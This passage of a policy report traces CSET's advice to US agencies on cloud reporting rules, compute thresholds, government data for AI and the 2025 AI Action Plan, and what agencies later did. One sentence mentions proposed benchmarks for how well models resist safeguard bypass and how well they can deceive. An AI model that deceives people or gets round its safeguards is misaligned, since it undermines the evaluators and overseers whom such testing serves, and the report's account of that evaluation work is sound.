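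An attacker can escape customer identification in the same way, as Feldgoise and Dohmen acknowledged, but they still thought it worth starting without allies. The reason seems to be that it asks honest customers for a name and a payment record, which are less sensitive than information about an unreleased model. The other requirement would wait for allies, but the comment sets no date and does not say how many countries would have to join, so a few reluctant governments could delay it indefinitely.

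### Compute thresholds

Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended identifying large models by a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run falls under a rule. CSET had recommended the same method in an earlier comment on the advanced computing chips rule, which tightened BIS's export controls in October 2023. In both filings, CSET called the method imperfect but probably the best available. It is presumably attractive because a provider can measure a customer's computing use without inspecting the model.

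BIS would have to set the reporting threshold carefully. If it is too low, officials will receive more reports than they can read, and if it is too high, they will miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. A developer may also train a model several times, crossing the threshold each time, with the worrying ability appearing only in the last version. Officials would then learn little about the finished model from an early report.

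Developers might also avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud providers. Suppose providers must report any run above 100 units of computation. A developer that needs 240 units could rent 80 from each of three providers, and none of them would have to report it.

If BIS lowered the threshold to 75 to catch all three pieces, the developer could add a fourth provider and rent 60 units from each. The lower threshold would also bring in other customers. If 20 ordinary training runs a year exceed 100 units and 60 exceed 75, BIS would have three times as many reports to review and would still miss the developer's run.

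Feldgoise and Dohmen were confident that developers could spread training across data centres, but said only that developers "may" be able to spread it across providers. Splitting a run also slows training, because the separate sites have to exchange results over slower connections. Customer identification would help if BIS could add up one customer's use across all providers. But providers would then have to report smaller runs too, and a developer trying to hide could rent under several names. Feldgoise and Dohmen raised the problem but did not propose a solution.

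Thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. NTIA mentioned an AI industry rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. If computation fell at the same rate, a model that needed 100 units this year would need 25 next year, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Size limits have the same problem. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, yet only the older model was big enough to meet the order's definition.

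NTIA therefore treated computation as a first filter, to be followed by a closer look at factors such as training data and tested abilities. CSET's advice to keep revising the threshold is a simpler way to handle the same problem, but it depends on BIS noticing each change in time.

### What became of the cloud rule

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting requirement, in January 2025. Customer identification rested on both that order and Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the revocation left in place. CSET had not wanted the reporting requirement to go ahead without the allies, and it did not, but the change of government explains this better than CSET's comment does. Without a final rule, BIS also had no occasion to answer CSET's objections.

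### Making government data usable by AI

In April 2024, the Commerce Department made a less contentious request, asking how it could make its public data easier for AI systems to use. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) responded for CSET on 16 July, drawing on their experience of working with the data.

CSET argued that the department should start by improving its public data for human users, because the same changes would help AI. The cheapest improvement would be better documentation. Each dataset should come with an explanation of what every figure counts and leaves out, how the department calculated it, and which conclusions it cannot support. The department presumably knew how researchers had misread its data, and could document those mistakes to warn others.

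Format was another obstacle for CSET's analysts, who had worked with Commerce data published as PDFs that varied between agencies and from year to year. They asked for files that software can read directly and users can download in bulk, with standard codes for organisations and occupations so that users could link datasets.

Some of the requests concerned BIS's own records, including the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. BIS already offered the list as a data file, but CSET asked the bureau to fill in every entry's country and effective date and to record changes consistently. If BIS sometimes edits an existing row and sometimes adds a new one, an analyst who counts rows may count the same company twice. An AI system using the file could repeat the error without any sign of it.

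CSET also suggested publishing data where AI developers already look for it, such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the research archive Zenodo. On GitHub, users could report errors publicly and see how the department had corrected them. Prize competitions could help extract older data from PDFs.

Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that when a developer trains a language model on many sources, a warning attached to one of them is unlikely to reach the person who reads the model's answer. They knew of no general solution, but suggested that the department use a standard summary, called a data card, or require licensees to pass the information on. They also asked it to check datasets for personal information before releasing them, and to record where a dataset under-represents some groups.

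Most of this is ordinary good practice in publishing data, and the department could adopt much of it without new technology or legislation. The filing says less about what AI systems need that human researchers do not, and gives no costs for cleaning up old records.

In January 2025 the department published guidelines, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data*, which cover documentation, machine-readable formats, licensing and data quality. CSET had addressed all four topics, but the evidence of its influence rates only *agrees*, because the department had already asked about data quality and dissemination in its request.

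## Advice to the White House on the 2025 AI Action Plan

Two weeks after President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, the administration asked the public what should go into it. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), dated 6 February, came from NITRD, an office that coordinates federal research on information technology. NITRD was collecting responses for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The notice invited "the highest priority policy actions" on any AI topic and suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy and procurement. The administration's stated aims were to sustain American dominance in AI and to spare companies unnecessary burdens.

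Responses could run to 15 pages and were due by 15 March. The Computing Research Association reported that there were 8,755. The government's page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, holds 10,068, even after NITRD removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The government's figure is better, and the association may have used an early count.

Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their responses without attribution, and OSTP did not publish a draft of the plan for comment. There was therefore little chance of finding evidence for the two stronger grades, *cited* and *changed*. Where the plan matches CSET's advice, the grade can only be *agrees*.

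CSET summarised its advice under three headings: American leadership in AI, competition with China, and AI's benefits and risks. It gave its reasons in the full submission, which is also available in Chinese translation as *RFI响应：人工智能（AI）行动计划的发展* (2025).

### Research, competition and talent

Private companies do most AI research, but they have little reason to study questions with no prospect of quick profit, such as how AI affects institutions and people's behaviour. CSET wanted the government to pay for that work at universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations. It also asked for more support for AI in biology, where large, standardised and labelled datasets were scarce. CSET proposed more resources for the academic groups that build specialised biological models, and rewards for researchers who collect data in a form that AI can use.

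CSET also thought the United States was relying too heavily on large generative models, which it considered close to the limits of scaling. China was also funding alternatives, including brain modelling and AI that learns by acting in a physical environment. Generative models have kept improving quickly since then, so the warning about scaling looks premature. Funding several approaches is still reasonable, because nobody knows which will work best in the long run.

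CSET's advice on competition was more interventionist. AI start-ups typically rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, then sell their products through app stores and software suites whose owners often have AI products of their own. CSET wanted policymakers to tackle the fees and contract terms that lock in cloud customers, and to stop companies from using their control of app stores and similar channels to shut out rivals. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department to monitor mergers closely and block them where necessary, and to monitor partnerships in which a large company works closely with an AI developer without facing the scrutiny a merger would get.

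CSET also believed that open-weight models help competition, and it advised the administration not to discourage their release unless a model crossed a clear, measurable threshold of risk. NTIA reached a similar conclusion in 2024. On foreign policy, CSET argued that countries that adopt American open models come to depend on American technology, may pay for related services, and have less need for Chinese models.

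CSET asked for more money for apprenticeships and for data on whether apprentices go on to well-paid jobs. It also wanted full funding for the federal programmes that community colleges use to pay for technical training. To bring specialists into government, it proposed AI scholarships whose recipients would then work in public service, as the National Science Foundation's CyberCorps programme already did for cybersecurity.

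### Competition with China

CSET proposed a task force in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to track both legal and illegal transfers of technology to China. In its view, China's main advantage had long been turning foreign science into commercial products, and AI is easy to obtain covertly because it is digital. When American officials exposed one channel, China found others, and no part of the US government was responsible for keeping up with them.

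CSET also wanted the government to gather much more open-source intelligence, which comes from public material such as research papers, patents and job data. According to CSET, China had about 100,000 people doing such work on American research, while US intelligence agencies still concentrated on secret sources. CSET does this kind of research itself, which gave it expertise but also a stake in the recommendation.

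American AI companies held some of the missing information. CSET suggested a reporting procedure that could require them to document how they train their models and to disclose unexpected abilities. Such a requirement would address the problem CSET had raised with NTIA a year earlier, that developers could refuse to answer questions about future models.

On export controls, CSET mainly asked the government to test whether they work. It recommended that, before imposing a new control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) state the control's goal, examine the assumptions behind it, estimate the cost to American and allied companies, and consider how China might respond. BIS would then regularly check the control's effect on China's AI and chip industries. CSET also warned against overusing the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with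 American technology, because those companies might redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would weaken later controls.

### Incidents, complaints and biological risks

CSET argued that people would be reluctant to use AI if they couldn't trust it or get redress when it failed, so it presented incident reporting as a way to speed up adoption. Under its proposal, federal agencies would have to track and investigate failures in sensitive uses, such as delivering public services or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Suppliers would have to tell an agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. In high-risk sectors such as health care and finance, the responsible agencies would set up their own reporting schemes.

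People would also get a standard way to challenge decisions made with the help of AI, and their complaints would help agencies find errors. CSET proposed protecting employees of AI companies from retaliation and giving them a secure hotline. They could use it to report, for example, that their company had failed to disclose an AI ability that threatened national security.

On biological risks, CSET pointed out that AI can't supply everything needed for an attack, so controlling AI alone would leave other routes open. It advised the government to treat limits on AI as one part of a broader biosecurity system. It also recommended that officials define which AI capabilities concern them and profile possible threats, since the danger depends on who is using a tool. CSET wanted new policies to state whether they cover models trained only on biological or chemical data.

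CSET wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop benchmarks for how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, how useful they are for making weapons, and how well they can deceive. The National Security Agency would contribute its knowledge of cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy would contribute its facilities for testing nuclear risks. Agencies that buy AI would require suppliers to provide test results.

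Suppliers would get simpler rules in return. A company selling to several agencies faced overlapping requirements, and even the military services had different policies on generative AI. CSET proposed a minimum standard for the whole government.

### The plan compared with CSET's requests

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. The table compares ten of CSET's requests with the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

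| CSET's request | The plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More federal research funding, including for non-technical fields | Priority for research into new AI approaches, with no amounts | Agrees in part |
| No discouragement of open models below a clear risk threshold | Support for open models, with release left to developers and no threshold | Agrees |
| Close monitoring of mergers and partnerships | Absent | None |
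| Apprenticeships, community colleges and public service scholarships | More apprenticeships, especially for building AI infrastructure, but no scholarships | Agrees in part |
| Export controls coordinated with allies and tested for effect | Coordination with allies, but no tests of effect | Agrees in part |
| Mandatory incident reporting by federal agencies | AI added to incident response plans, but no duty to report | Agrees in part |
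| Whistleblower protection and a hotline | Absent | None |
| Broad biosecurity system, with defined AI abilities of concern | Screening of DNA orders and customers, plus evaluations of AI | Agrees in part |
| Stronger federal role in evaluating AI | Evaluations led by CAISI, and federal support for the science of measurement | Agrees |
| A common minimum standard for procurement, with test results from suppliers | A shared procurement "toolbox" to promote uniformity, but no required test results | Agrees in part |

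The plan matches CSET's advice most closely on evaluation. It gives CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, the lead in testing advanced models for national security risks and involves other agencies with relevant expertise, as CSET had wanted. It also calls for AI testbeds, six years after CSET first proposed one, but through NSF and the Department of Energy instead of NIST.

Some smaller parts of the plan also match CSET's recommendations. CSET had asked for incentives to produce better biological data, and under the plan, agencies reviewing researchers' new proposals should consider the datasets those researchers have already produced. The plan also creates a centre for sharing information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. CSET had proposed a similar exchange with AI companies.

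Other respondents asked for many of the same things as CSET. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* reports that the plan included requests from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, on export controls, biosecurity, workforce, incident response and evaluation. The Institute for Progress also wanted the government to get better at evaluating models and enforcing export controls. Stanford HAI (2025) recommended promoting open innovation and science, and CRA asked for academic research funding and help for workers. A main request in the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* was that CAISI prioritize biological risks. Every company that sells AI to the government had a reason to want simpler procurement rules, so CSET is unlikely to have been alone in asking for them.

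More specific proposals would be better evidence of CSET's influence, because fewer respondents are likely to have made them. But CSET's most specific proposals are missing from the plan, including the technology transfer task force, the 24-hour deadline and the AI scholarships. The plan calls for more intelligence on foreign AI projects but doesn't mention open sources. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a survey of the responses, noted a proposal for scenario planning on export controls, which may have been CSET's. That isn't in the plan either.

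### Where the plan went the other way

CSET had wanted the FTC to police competition in AI more closely. The plan instead directs officials to review investigations that the FTC began under President Biden, to ensure that those investigations do not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to seek changes to past FTC orders where appropriate. Such a review pushes the FTC towards restraint, though it wouldn't stop the agency from challenging a merger.

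CSET and the White House both wanted to work with allies on export controls but disagreed about how to persuade them. CSET wanted BIS to explain its goals and share information. Under the plan, the government would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and tariffs against countries that didn't follow American controls. CSET had warned that heavy use of the rule would drive companies away from American technology. The plan also calls for new controls on components of chipmaking machines, which is closer to Matheny's 2019 advice to control the equipment.

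The plan adds a requirement, which CSET had not requested, that agencies contract only with developers of large language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A single rule for all agencies could make procurement more uniform, but it doesn't address whether a system is safe or suits the task, which CSET's proposed test results were meant to show.

### What agencies had done by August 2026

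The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked public evidence on the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. "Complete" meant that the administration had produced a public output, such as guidance or a programme, whether or not it had achieved its purpose.

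CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of another model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. CSET had wanted evaluations to inform decisions about whether to use a system, and it was unclear whether this part of its request had been met.

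Procurement had also moved forward. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, had set up purchasing tools and negotiated agreements with AI suppliers. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

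Biosecurity had made the least visible progress of the three. The plan called for enforceable DNA screening rules for institutions with federal research funding, in place of voluntary assurances. It also called for a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither, though some of the work may not be public. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded life science, but it relied on suppliers' own statements that they followed it.

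The Labor Department had announced about $50 million in retraining grants and opened an online portal for AI apprenticeships, but the Wilson Center found much less evidence that agencies and their partners had trained workers.

### CSET's reaction and later requests

CSET's published reaction to the plan was mostly favourable. Its *Trump's Plan for AI* noted that the plan included many recommendations from the public responses, such as support for open models and research on how AI systems work, but did not claim any of them for CSET. CSET also noted that the proposals relied on the powers of federal agencies and focused on the near term. It traced the plan's pressure on states with burdensome AI laws to requests from several major companies and to a similar proposal that had failed in Congress.

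CSET criticised the plan for leaving out solar and wind power and, above all, immigration, which Google and many other respondents had called important for attracting talent. But CSET's March submission hadn't discussed immigration either. In its reaction, CSET also didn't mention that the plan left out mergers, whistleblowers and public complaints, although CSET had asked for action on all three. CSET (2025) later published a tracker showing which agencies were responsible for each of the plan's provisions.

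In April 2025, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced that OSTP and NITRD would also draw on the Action Plan responses, which included CSET's March submission, when writing a new strategic plan for AI research. In September, OSTP (2025) asked for responses by 27 October on which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. CSET does not appear to have published a response. Its next filing to OSTP, in December, was on the American scientific enterprise as a whole.

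### How the advice had changed since the Biden years

In March 2022, CSET answered an earlier OSTP request about the strategic plan for AI research. The first of the 15 recommendations in its response, *Recommendations to OSTP*, was to "adopt caution" in long-term research that might produce general-purpose or human-like AI. In 2025, CSET left out that warning and advised the government to support several routes to advanced AI, partly because China was doing so.

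In 2025, CSET kept much of its earlier advice on risk and made some of it firmer. It had asked OMB in 2023 to make agencies report incidents, and in 2025 it added a deadline for suppliers. In early 2024 it had suggested to NIST that professional bodies protect whistleblowers, but in 2025 it wanted the government to do so. But it dropped its proposal for an international blacklist of unsafe companies and countries.

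In 2025, CSET changed its emphasis more than its advice. It put American leadership first, China second and risk last, and it justified several safeguards by saying they would help people adopt AI. This was partly because OSTP asked how to sustain American dominance, whereas OMB had asked how agencies should manage their own AI. CSET still asked for merger enforcement, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection, even though OSTP had warned against burdening companies.
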